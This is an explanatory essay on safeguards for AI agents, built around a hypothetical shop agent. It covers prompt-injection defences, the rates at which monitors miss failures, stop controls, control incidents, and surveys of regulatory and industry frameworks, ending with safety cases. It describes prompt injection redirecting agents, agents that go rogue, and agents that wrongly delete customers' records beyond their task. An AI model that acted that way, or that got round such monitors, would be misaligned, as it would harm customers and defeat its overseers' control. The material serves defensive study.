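CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions, reduces the number of tasks the agent can finish. Debenedetti and colleagues reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Some of the lost tasks required the agent to follow instructions inside a document, as when a user asks it to do whatever a colleague's email says. CaMeL is designed to prevent such instructions from determining the agent's actions, so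 a better model would not necessarily recover those tasks.

If the shop's success rate also fell by seven percentage points, employees would have to handle another 70 tasks a day. At six minutes each, that is seven hours, or nearly one full-time job. The comparison makes the undefended agent look better than it is, because it leaves out what attackers would take.

The shop can reduce the loss in performance by isolating only the tasks that need it. When a customer asks about a delivery date, the agent can only read her records. An injected instruction could at worst make it give her a wrong answer, so an undefended agent may be good enough. The full design is justified when the agent both reads text from outside and can pay out money. The shop then needs a reliable way to sort tasks, and a customer who asks about a delivery and then wants a refund has to wait while the software moves her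 to the other agent.

### Logs and backups against the right to erasure

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company normally has to act within a month. Exceptions include data that the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. The shop may therefore have to keep the accounting record of a refund while erasing the conversation that led to it.

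Some of the shop's safeguards make this difficult. A hash chain reveals every change to an old log entry, including a lawful erasure. The protection that stops the agent from altering the backups also makes it hard for employees to remove one customer's data from them.

One solution is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and to calculate the chain's fingerprints from the encrypted entries. When a customer asks for erasure, the shop destroys her key. Her data then becomes unreadable in the database, the log and every backup, but the fingerprints still match. The drawback is that an agent that wrongly deleted 4,000 keys would do as much damage as one that deleted 4,000 customers' records, and the backups would not help. The shop should therefore keep the keys where the agent has no access, and hold each deleted key for two weeks before destroying it and all its copies. That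 still leaves time to meet the one-month deadline.

Without separate keys, restoring an old backup brings back the records of every customer the shop has erased since the backup was made. The shop needs to keep a list of erased customer numbers outside the database so that it can repeat the erasures after each restoration.

Deciding how long to keep the data is harder, because a customer may not notice for years that her warranty is missing. The shop could keep warranty records for the full five-year term and delete the text of conversations after 90 days, but it could then no longer investigate older mistakes in detail.

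### Whether robustness costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) uses a simple model to show that a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, sometimes can't maximize both accuracy and robustness. Suppose the shop has a program that uses two kinds of clue to separate genuine refund claims from false ones.

- One strong clue is +1 or −1 and points to the right answer 95% of the time.
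- Each of 10,000 weak clues, such as details of the wording, is a number that averages +0.03 for genuine claims and −0.03 for false ones. The clues vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1, so a single one is almost worthless.

The average of the 10,000 weak clues has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its expected value is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so a program that relies on the average is right 99.9% of the time.

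Now suppose an attacker can shift every clue by 0.06. The shift is hardly noticeable in any one clue and doesn't change the sign of the strong clue, but it moves the average from −0.03 to +0.03, which makes nearly every false claim look genuine.

| What the program uses | Accuracy on ordinary claims | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the weak clues | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong clue only | 95% | 95% |

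Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer combination escapes this. If the strong clue is right with probability *p* and a classifier is wrong on a share δ of ordinary cases, then against such an attacker

accuracy under attack ≤ δ*p* / (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.95, a program that is 99% accurate on ordinary claims can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

Real image classifiers show a milder version of the effect. Madry and colleagues reported in 2018 that training on attacked images lowered a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3% and raised its accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5% to 45.8%.

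Later researchers disputed that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. Yang and colleagues (2020) found that images of different classes in several standard collections differed by more than the attacks could change them. An accurate and robust classifier must therefore exist for those images, even if current training methods don't find it. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) traced part of the loss in accuracy to a shortage of training data and reduced it by adding unlabelled examples. Both results suggest that better methods could make image classifiers robust with much less loss of accuracy.

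The shop is probably closer to the original model. An attacker can rewrite an entire message but not the shop's delivery records, so the shop can't safely rely on any difference between honest and dishonest wording. It should therefore base refunds on its records, even if a program that also used the wording would make fewer mistakes with honest customers.

### Setting limits before comparing costs

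An owner could try to settle all these conflicts by pricing everything and choosing the design with the lowest total cost, but the answer may depend on a price nobody knows. The table compares three designs for preventing the loss of customer records, with invented running costs. In the third design, the employee catches 85% of the wrongful deletions that reach them, independently of the other safeguards.

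| Safeguards | Wrongful deletions that get through | One loss of records in | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter and a monitor | 1.81% | 15 years | $40 |
| The same, with deletion rights withheld from tasks that don't need them | 0.9% | 30 years | $60 |
| All of these, with an employee approving every deletion | 0.14% | 200 years | $100 |

Suppose the owner guesses that losing the records would cost $200,000. Moving from the first design to the second costs $7,300 a year and prevents one loss in 30 years, which is worth about $6,600 a year, so the first design is the better choice. If the owner had guessed $250,000, the second would have been better.

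A safer procedure is to set fixed limits on the worst losses first, then compare costs only among the designs that meet them. The shop's owner accepts at most one loss of records in 30 years, which rules out the first design, however cheap it is. Choosing 30 years still requires a judgement about how much the records are worth, but the owner makes it once, before knowing which answer would be convenient, and nobody can later relax the limit to get faster replies.

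Fixed limits work best if there are few of them. "Never block a road" and "never move before a person has checked" are both reasonable rules, but a car that has just had a collision may be unable to obey both.

### When halting on an alarm is worth the cost

For losses without a fixed limit, the owner can compare costs directly. On average, one task a day is worth stopping, and the shop's general monitor catches 95% of such tasks. It also wrongly flags about 20 sound tasks a day. If the software halts every flagged task, and halting a sound one costs $5 in staff time and annoyed customers, the false alarms cost about $100 a day.

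If a caught failure saves $50, halting saves about $48 a day and loses the shop $52 overall. If it saves $5,000, the shop gains about $4,650 a day. In general, halting pays if

*d* × *b* × *L* > *g* × *c*,

where *d* is the detection rate, *b* the number of bad tasks a day, *L* the loss that a halt prevents, *g* the number of false alarms and *c* the cost of each. Here, the break-even value of *L* is 100 / 0.95, or about $105.

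*L* has to be an average over all failures, because a rare disaster can outweigh many small mistakes. If one in 100 of the tasks worth stopping is a mass deletion that costs $200,000, and the others cost $50 each, the average is about $2,050, and halting appears well worth the cost.

But the shop's other safeguards already stop all but 0.9% of mass deletions. If the general monitor has to handle only the remaining deletions, they add $18 to the average, which falls to about $68. Halting every flagged task then costs more than it saves. The value of a safeguard depends on what the others miss, so the shop should repeat this calculation whenever it adds or removes one.

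The shop can also halt only some flagged tasks. Wrongly closing a customer's account might cost $500, so it makes sense to halt a flagged closure but let a flagged $50 refund continue and check it the next day. Another option is to make halting cheaper. If an employee reviewed each flagged task so quickly that a false alarm cost only $1, the break-even value would fall to $21, and halting would be worthwhile even for small refunds.

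### As low as reasonably practicable

An owner who meets a limit may still not have done enough. British safety law generally requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers describe such a risk as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

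Unlike an ordinary comparison of costs, this can require a precaution that costs somewhat more than it saves. The law doesn't fix how much more. As a rule of thumb for risks to the public, Britain's Health and Safety Executive has mentioned factors from about 2 where the risk is low to about 10 where it is high.

In the shop, having an employee approve every deletion would cost another $14,600 a year. It would reduce the expected number of record losses from one in 30 years to one in 200, which is worth about $5,600 a year. The precaution fails an ordinary cost-benefit comparison because it costs about 2.6 times its benefit, but under the ALARP test the answer depends on how serious the risk is. That test was written for injuries and deaths, and an owner who risks only the shop's own money can reasonably use the ordinary comparison. Here customers' warranties are also at risk, which is a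 good reason to apply a stricter standard.

The test's reliance on numbers for both sides of the comparison is also a weakness that matters for AI, because an owner who underestimates how often the agent fails will find nearly every precaution disproportionate.

### Ranking the principles in advance

Nobody can calculate beforehand how much every conflict will reduce performance, and an agent may run into one in the middle of a task. It can then use a stated ranking to decide which requirement takes priority. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) summarises the draft as putting predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence and unchecked autonomy.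 The draft also contains red lines that neither users nor the businesses deploying the models can override.

The draft handles the conflict between resisting attack and accepting correction according to the source of an instruction. A model must accept correction and shutdown from authorised people, and resist attempts to change its core rules through web pages and other outside content. Any agent it delegates work to must also honour shutdown instructions. Microsoft plans to revise the draft after a six-week consultation and use it to guide model development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well models will follow it.

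Such a ranking prevents some useful work. The red line against assisting cyberattacks rules out exploit code, which companies also use to test their own defences. A ranking can also be too general to settle a particular case. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's cars put human control ahead of their own judgement, as Microsoft's draft would recommend, and problems arose because too few people were available to respond to the cars.

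A ranking for a particular system can be more specific. The shop's ranking might put leaving other customers' records alone first, then obeying a command to stop, then completing or cancelling any payment under way, and then finishing the task. For a driverless taxi after a collision, checking that nobody is under the car would rank above clearing the lane.

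## What standards, laws and agent frameworks require

Microsoft's draft code applies only to Microsoft's own models, and Microsoft can rewrite it at any time. Other frameworks differ widely in whom they bind and what happens to those who ignore them.

Regulators can fine anyone within a law's scope who breaks it. A certifiable standard is not binding by itself, but a customer can insist on a certificate, in which case an inspector checks the company against the standard's requirements. There is no penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance. A company can drop its own rules, but it can also enforce them strictly in products it controls. Huawei, for example, forbids agents on its HarmonyOS operating system from disabling the functions that let a user go back or end a program.

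Voluntary texts can acquire legal force. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A shop can also write voluntary guidance into its contract with a supplier.

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers how a company assigns responsibilities and assesses risks. A company can obtain it without anyone measuring how often its agent fails.

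### The EU AI Act

Most of the Act's safety requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Four articles cover much of the six principles.

Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them through design where it can, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance. The shop followed a similar procedure when it decided to accept one loss of records in 30 years. But the Act doesn't set the threshold. A provider could choose to accept one loss a year, and a regulator would have to show that this was inappropriate for the system's purpose.

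Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, and other articles require companies to keep these logs for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the shop, whose customers may not notice for years that a warranty is missing.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to override or reverse its output and to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar, but it sets no time limit for the halt. It also requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, although the developer survey described earlier gives little reason to think that awareness makes people check more.

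Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and can use backups or fail-safe plans to make the system robust. If the system keeps learning while in use, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort what it learns later.

None of the four articles directly limits what a system can access, probably because the drafters were thinking mostly of systems that score or classify people. A provider would have to derive such limits from its risk analysis under Article 9.

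These duties were set to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, a provider that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

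The shop agent is not high-risk. If the shop sells in the EU, its customers have to know that they are dealing with an AI system, but the Act doesn't require a stop button. It would if the agent also assessed whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

### NIST's risk framework and its work on agents

The best-known federal framework in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Its four functions for organisations are govern (assign responsibilities), map (work out the system's context and risks), measure (test the system) and manage (decide what to do about the results).

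NIST's framework calls for organisations to decide explicitly whether to go ahead, based partly on whether the remaining risk exceeds their stated tolerance. Its safety metrics include how quickly people respond to a failure. It also calls for someone to have the means and the responsibility to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NIST wrote the framework before agents came into wide use, and it gives little guidance on tool permissions.

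NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* is meant to fill such gaps. NIST holds technical meetings and writes voluntary guidelines, which industry can use to develop its own standards. It also plans to support open protocols for agents and research into their security and identity. The work is still at an early stage. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December. The taxonomy doesn't impose requirements, but it provides a shared vocabulary that helps people write them.

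The most concrete federal text on agents so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's name for all AI.) It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
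| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; shut down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies note that the practices may also suit deployers. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the mid-October federal guidance the government's most detailed on securing sandboxes during model tests.

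The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If the shop agent deleted a town's customer records by mistake, this would probably be a control incident, but deleting the same records because of an instruction hidden in an email would not be. An organisation that reported only control incidents would therefore leave out successful prompt injections.

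The "recover" stage concerns whether the agent is safe to restart. Restoring what the agent damaged doesn't appear among the ten headings.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's framework, the source of the four approval triggers described earlier, is also voluntary but was written for agents from the start. The digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) announced the first version on 22 January. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

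The framework addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It has four parts: limiting the risks before deployment, making named people accountable, adding technical controls, and giving users what they need to use the agent responsibly. Its most useful general advice is to prefer fixed controls to instructions in a prompt, which the shop already does.

IMDA recommends assessing how severe an error is likely to be, and how likely one is to happen, for each use of an agent. Severity depends partly on whether the error can be reversed, and likelihood depends partly on the agent's autonomy and exposure to outside systems. Dayos, a business software company, used a similar assessment for its own IT requests, scoring each type for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step.

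| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Resetting a password | Act without an engineer; a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changing security settings | Nothing |

IMDA gives no numbers for acceptable failure rates or spending, so each organisation has to choose its own. For example, at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, the human resources director authorises a maximum total payment before each monthly run of the payroll agent, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware outside the agent blocks any payment beyond the authorised limits. The agent never receives the salaries or bank details, so a hidden instruction cannot make it reveal them.

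The framework also includes an example of a containment test. City Developments, a property company, had an internal agent that was supposed to show employees only the data they were authorised to see. Testers used seven accounts with different permissions across four areas of the business. For instance, they would log in as someone with access to property data and gradually steer the conversation towards hotel revenue. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. The shop could run a similar test by signing in as one customer and asking about another's orders.

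IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes require a new review. A small change to a prompt may need only a light check, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. Even a new prompt can make earlier test results obsolete, so the light check should include rerunning some tests.

### The Singapore companion report: who has to do what

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus collects practices from developers, governments and researchers around the world. Its ten principles overlap heavily with the six used here. For each of the ten, the report divides the work among the companies involved.

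| Principle | The agent's developer | The organisation that deploys it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Ties permissions to the current task | Decides which further actions need fresh authorisation |
| Traceable identity | Builds the system that issues credentials | Manages the credentials and renews them when the model changes |
| Auditability | Records inputs, tool calls, results and rejected plans | Protects the logs and sets alerts |
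| Validated deployment | Builds tests of the agent's behaviour | Decides how much autonomy to grant and when to change it |
| Adversarial resilience | Keeps attacking the whole agent in tests | Tests its own tools, connections and suppliers |
| Multi-agent stability | Sets rules for delegation and studies how errors spread | Tests the agents together |
| Runtime assurance | Builds memory checkpoints and checks new information before storing it | Sets the thresholds for stepping in and the rules for keeping memory |
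| Interruptibility | Puts stop and override controls outside the agent's reasoning | Decides what level of trouble justifies a stop |
| Legibility | Presents plans and tool choices so that reviewers can follow them | Chooses which decisions to bring to users' attention |
| Human oversight | Builds the points where the agent must wait for a person | Chooses the form of oversight for each kind of action |

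Cloud companies also have duties, such as providing isolated environments. Whoever controls the environment where an agent ran has to undo its effects. At PocketOS, that was the cloud provider. The shop should settle by contract who will restore its data and how quickly.

This division of labour is the report's most practical contribution, because a safeguard can easily be left out when two companies each assume the other has built it. If the shop buys its agent, it can go through the table with the supplier and ask who has done each task.

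According to the report, the EU requires a stop button for high-risk systems, a Chinese standards committee calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", and Singapore's IMDA recommends that a kill switch run on a separate system that the agent cannot alter. The report treats least privilege as one of the clearest areas of agreement among governments and multi-agent stability as one of the newest.

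The report describes its findings as exploratory and lists several gaps. It covers agents that malfunction or that someone misuses or attacks, but not agents that work exactly as engineered and effectively pursue the wrong goal. It also leaves out harm that spreads through society to people not involved in an agent's operation. Self-improving agents, flaws in tools from outside suppliers, and the question of who pays for an agent's mistakes all need further work.

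The document also doesn't cover how to retire an agent. When the shop replaces its agent, it will have to withdraw the old credentials, end any background jobs and keep the logs. An old agent with valid credentials and no one monitoring it would be an easy target.

### OWASP's list of agent risks

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026, from the security non-profit OWASP, takes attacks as its starting point and lists ways agents go wrong. An attacker may change the agent's goal, misuse its tools or permissions, run unexpected code, or plant false information in its memory. Weaknesses can also come from outside suppliers or messages between agents. The remaining entries are cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in the agent, and rogue agents that depart from their intended role.

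To prevent cascading failures, OWASP advises checking every sensitive tool call against a rule written as code and setting limits in advance on how much damage can spread, such as the shop's refund cap. It also recommends snapshots so that an owner can restore an agent's memory after someone has corrupted it.

The list is little help in preventing ordinary mistakes. A shop could defend against all ten risks and still have an agent that misreads orders and refunds the wrong items every day. Such mistakes can happen without the agent being hijacked or going rogue, and they may not spread any further.

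### OpenAI's and Google's practices

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* proposes seven practices for organisations: checking that an agent suits its task, limiting its actions, giving it cautious defaults, making its activity readable, monitoring it automatically, making it traceable to someone, and keeping the ability to stop it. OpenAI would exclude some actions and require a person to authorise others. The paper offers these practices as a starting point and does not include the tests a buyer would need to verify them.

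OpenAI has chosen to build specific safeguards into its products. Its web-browsing agent Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real consequences. It also refuses some high-risk tasks and requires the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, describes an agent with network access off by default and permission to edit files only in its current workspace. A buyer can check settings like these, although OpenAI could change them in an update.

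Google's published approach to agent security has three principles: an agent needs clearly identified human controllers, limited powers, and observable actions. Google would adjust an agent's permissions to the user's current purpose instead of fixing them once. It also treats agent logs as a target for attackers, because they can contain sensitive inputs. A separate Google Cloud review recommends grouping an agent's actions so that someone can undo each group as a unit.

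### What each framework specifies

The table compares these texts with the industrial standards from earlier sections. "Fixed threshold" means the text gives a number, and "own threshold" means the organisation must set one. "Mechanism" means the text names a feature or procedure, such as a log or a stop button, and "aim" means it states only a goal. A dash means the text covers the point barely or not at all. Some marks are debatable, particularly where a text mentions a mechanism only as an example.

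| Framework | Kind | Reliability | Robustness | Containment | Monitorability | Intervenability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Standard | Fixed threshold | Mechanism | Mechanism | Fixed threshold | Fixed threshold | – |
| ISO 26262 | Standard | Fixed threshold | Mechanism | Mechanism | Fixed threshold | Own threshold | – |
| ISO 21448 | Standard | – | Own threshold | – | Mechanism | Mechanism | – |
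| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Technical specification | – | – | – | Aim | Mechanism | – |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law | Own threshold | Aim | – | Mechanism | Mechanism | Aim |
| NIST's risk framework | Voluntary guidance | Own threshold | Own threshold | – | Aim | Mechanism | Aim |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Mechanism | Mechanism | Mechanism | Own threshold | Mechanism | Aim |
| Singapore companion report | Voluntary guidance | Own threshold | Mechanism | Mechanism | Mechanism | Mechanism | Mechanism |
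| OWASP's list | Voluntary guidance | – | Mechanism | Own threshold | Mechanism | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| OpenAI's practices | Company practice | Aim | Aim | Mechanism | Mechanism | Mechanism | Aim |
| Google's practices | Company practice | – | Mechanism | Mechanism | Mechanism | Aim | Mechanism |

Intervenability is the most widely specified principle. Almost every text names a way to stop or override the system, but few set a time limit. A stop that takes an hour could satisfy most of them, yet it would be too slow to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds. ISO 26262 is a better model. Engineers work out how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous, and the car has to reach a safe state within that time. The shop could likewise require its database to start refusing every command within two seconds of a stop.

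Texts written about AI agents specify containment well, but the EU AI Act and NIST's general framework barely mention it. A company that followed only the law could overlook the safeguard that would have prevented several of the worst incidents of 2026.

Reversibility is the most poorly specified of the principles. Four texts don't mention it, and four others treat it only as a goal or as a factor in assessing risk. The EU Act's right to "reverse the output" can undo the rejection of a loan application, but it can't restore a deleted database. IT departments already set two suitable limits for backups: how much recent data may be lost and how long restoration may take. The shop might set these at one hour of data and four hours of downtime. PocketOS's 30-hour outage would have exceeded the downtime limit.

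No text written for agents sets a fixed threshold for any principle. A single threshold for all agents would make little sense, since an error rate that is acceptable for hotel suggestions would be too high for drug doses. Industrial standards instead set thresholds according to the severity of the hazard, and Al-Refai and colleagues propose a similar graded certification for agents. They also found that all four fields they surveyed, which include power systems and communication networks, lack standard tests for trustworthiness. Without such tests, two companies could report the same failure rate after measuring different things.

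Until then, whoever deploys an agent has to supply most of the numbers, preferably before testing it.

### How far practice follows

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on actual products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They screened 95 candidates and selected 30 widely used agents: 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. They looked for public information on 45 points for each agent, as of the end of 2025.

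| Subject | Public information on the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Stopping | 20 had a documented way to pause or stop; four ran autonomously without one |
| Isolation | Nine had a documented sandbox or virtual machine |
| Other guardrails | Nine had none documented |
| Activity records | Ten showed detailed actions and reasoning; six showed only summarised reasoning |
| Usage monitoring | 12 had none, or only warned users who reached a usage limit |
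| Safety results | 25 published no internal results |

These counts roughly match the comparison of frameworks. Stop controls are the most common safeguard in both frameworks and products, though on some business platforms a user can only stop all agents at once. The shop would then have to halt every customer's task to end a single bad one. The Index's published findings don't count the agents that can undo their actions, so they don't measure progress on reversibility, the principle that frameworks specify worst.

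Approval requirements also varied by type of product. Three command-line agents asked for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments. Perplexity's browser agent Comet ran without such checks once a user had started it.

Of the 13 business platforms, seven described options for setting up guardrails but no sandboxing or containment. The division of duties in the Singapore companion report matters most for these seven, because a customer who leaves the options off may have no guardrails. In Staufer and colleagues' example of HubSpot's business agents, the customer cannot inspect how the model behaves and HubSpot cannot foresee every use, so each lacks information the other has.

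The researchers looked for public information on eight safety points and found none in 135 of 240 cases. Only four products had safety documents for the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Even a thorough evaluation of a model would reveal little about the permissions and tools that determine what an agent can damage.

A safeguard may exist even if information about it is missing. The researchers did not test the products, and only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments when asked to check their entries. Companies may also have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. But a shop choosing a supplier lacks the same information, and it can ask for evidence before signing a contract.

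The Index also describes the market just before Singapore launched its framework and before the companion report appeared. It can therefore serve as a baseline for judging whether the 2026 guidance changes products, but it cannot yet show whether companies have followed that guidance.

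## Judging whether the requirements are met: the safety case

Once a shop has evidence from its supplier and its own tests, someone has to decide whether that evidence is enough. Test results and design documents don't settle this on their own, so engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power connect them in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

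### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with one claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the shop claims that its filter stops nine in ten wrongful deletions, and its evidence is that the filter stopped 90 of 100 planted ones. The argument is that the planted deletions resemble those the agent actually attempts. People often leave the argument unwritten, and in this example it is the part most likely to be wrong.

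The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described this structure in the 1950s and included rebuttals, which are conditions under which the evidence would not support the claim. Most safety arguments need to state such conditions, because their evidence makes a claim more probable without proving it.

Pan and colleagues recommend writing a short "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy. It states the system's function, its operating conditions, what counts as a failure, the measurements, the tests, the monitoring and the limits of the evidence. Their worked example covers driverless cars on California's roads from December 2017 to November 2019, and counts each exit from autonomous mode as a failure. Failures per mile fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI. Waymo's fell by about 2%, which could have been chance, so they recommend continuing to monitor it rather than reporting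 progress. Under limits, they warn against pooling these events with collisions. Even a falling rate would not have shown that the cars were safe, because a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over.

### UL 4600

The American standards organisation UL issued UL 4600, its standard for autonomous products, in 2020. It requires developers to write a safety case covering "essentially the entirety of the material necessary for safety assurance". The standard includes long lists of prompts, mostly about road vehicles, to alert developers to hazards and weak arguments they might overlook. Working through the prompts is one way to find counter-evidence before release.

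According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, ANSI/UL 4600 sets no performance criteria or pass mark. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard gives criteria for assessing a safety case but doesn't prescribe its form. A developer could therefore meet the standard with a modest safety target, so a buyer has to read the target as well as the certificate.

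After release, the developer must track safety performance indicators, each of which ties a measurement and a limit to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes them as a way of collecting counter-evidence throughout a product's life. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes did not show up in its injury rate, but an indicator attached to the claim "our cars recognise closed lanes" would have crossed its limit at the first few incidents.

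### The York methods: AMLAS and SACE

Researchers at the University of York have published two step-by-step methods for building a safety case. AMLAS (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) applies to a single machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a matching part of the argument. In the data stage, developers must show that their examples are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Counter-evidence comes mainly from verification, which uses data the developers did not see during training. At deployment, engineers plan how to handle wrong outputs and how to check during operation that their assumptions about the system's surroundings still hold.

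The shop can't follow AMLAS for a language model it rents, because it has no access to the training data. It could use AMLAS for the small classifier that decides which tasks need deletion rights, if it trains that classifier itself.

SACE (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022) covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. It calls for evidence about the operating context, the design and the system's response to failures. It also asks engineers to search for hazardous scenarios, including ones in which nothing has broken. One of its eight stages concerns operation outside the intended context. The system has to detect that it is leaving that context and remain safe, as the shop agent does when it passes a spreadsheet of 400 accounts to an employee.

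### A short case for the shop agent

In *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Adler and colleagues divide the safety case for an AI component into two main claims. The first is that the system meets a numerical target with a stated level of confidence. The second is that safety measures have made the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable.

The shop's numerical claim could be:

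*While the agent handles routine customer requests, a wrongful deletion gets past the safeguards at most once in 30 years, and the shop can then restore the records.*

The table gives the supporting claims, with invented test results.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts a wrongful deletion about once in 100,000 tasks. | Three starts in 300,000 varied runs | Test | Three attempts in 30 days |
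| Half of these starts fail because the task has no deletion rights. | The login system withholds the rights, and the agent cannot change it. Logs show how many attempts this stops. | Design and test | A delivery question handled with deletion rights |
| The filter and the monitor together miss 1.8% of the rest. | Both missed 18 of 1,000 planted deletions. | Test | A higher share of misses in a monthly repeat |
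| An employee can stop a bulk deletion before it runs. | The database holds bulk deletions for ten minutes. | Design | A bulk deletion that runs at once |
| | In 300 practice stops, the database refused every later command within two seconds. | Stop drill | A command that gets through |
| The shop can restore lost records within four hours. | 30 successful restorations from a backup the agent cannot reach | Restore drill | A late or failed restoration |

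With these results, the calculation gives the same estimates as before: a wrongful deletion gets through about once in 30 years, and a permanent loss happens about once in 300 years.

The calculation includes no risk reduction from the stop control because the employee presses the button in response to the monitor's alarm, and the monitor is already counted. If the monitor misses a deletion, the employee probably will too.

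### Where the argument is weakest

The estimate of 30 years has almost no margin. With only three starts in 300,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as one in 34,000 tasks, or one start every 34 days. With 18 misses in 1,000, the true miss rate could be 2.8%. If both figures are that bad, a wrongful deletion gets through about every six and a half years. The best guess is therefore that the system meets the target, but the evidence is far too weak to be confident of it.

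More testing would narrow the range, but changing the design would help more. Over half of the remaining misses occur because the filter and the monitor both rely on a customer number that the agent fills in. If they took the number from the login system instead, they should together miss about 0.8% of planted deletions, and the best estimate would rise from 30 years to about 68. If a new test of 1,000 planted deletions found eight misses, the pessimistic estimate would still be only about 12 years.

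Having an employee approve every deletion would raise the pessimistic estimate to about 80 years, provided the employee catches 85% of the bad deletions and doesn't miss the same ones as the software. In the earlier calculation, this precaution cost 2.6 times what it saved. At the pessimistic rates it would roughly pay for itself, so the shop has good reason to require approval until it has better data.

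Even with both changes, the argument still depends on the assumption that planted deletions resemble real ones. The programmer who wrote the filter is a bad choice to write the test, because they may overlook the same kinds of deletion again. The first supporting claim also covers only accidents, so the shop needs a separate argument about attacks, based on permissions instead of rates.

### When to redo the judgement

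The shop can choose the limit on an indicator by calculating how often it would cause a false alarm. If wrongful attempts normally occur once per 100 days, a limit of three in 30 days would be reached by chance in about one in 280 periods. If the rate rose tenfold, any given 30-day period would have a 58% chance of reaching the limit. The indicator is therefore good at confirming a large rise but can miss a small one for a long time.

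Some changes should reopen the case before any indicator moves.

| Change | What the shop can no longer rely on |
|---|---|
| A new model or prompt | The rate of wrongful deletions, and the tests of the filter and monitor, since the new agent may write its commands differently |
| A new tool | The list of unsafe actions, and the stop drill until it covers the new tool |
| A new permission | The claim about withheld rights, and the estimate of the worst possible loss |
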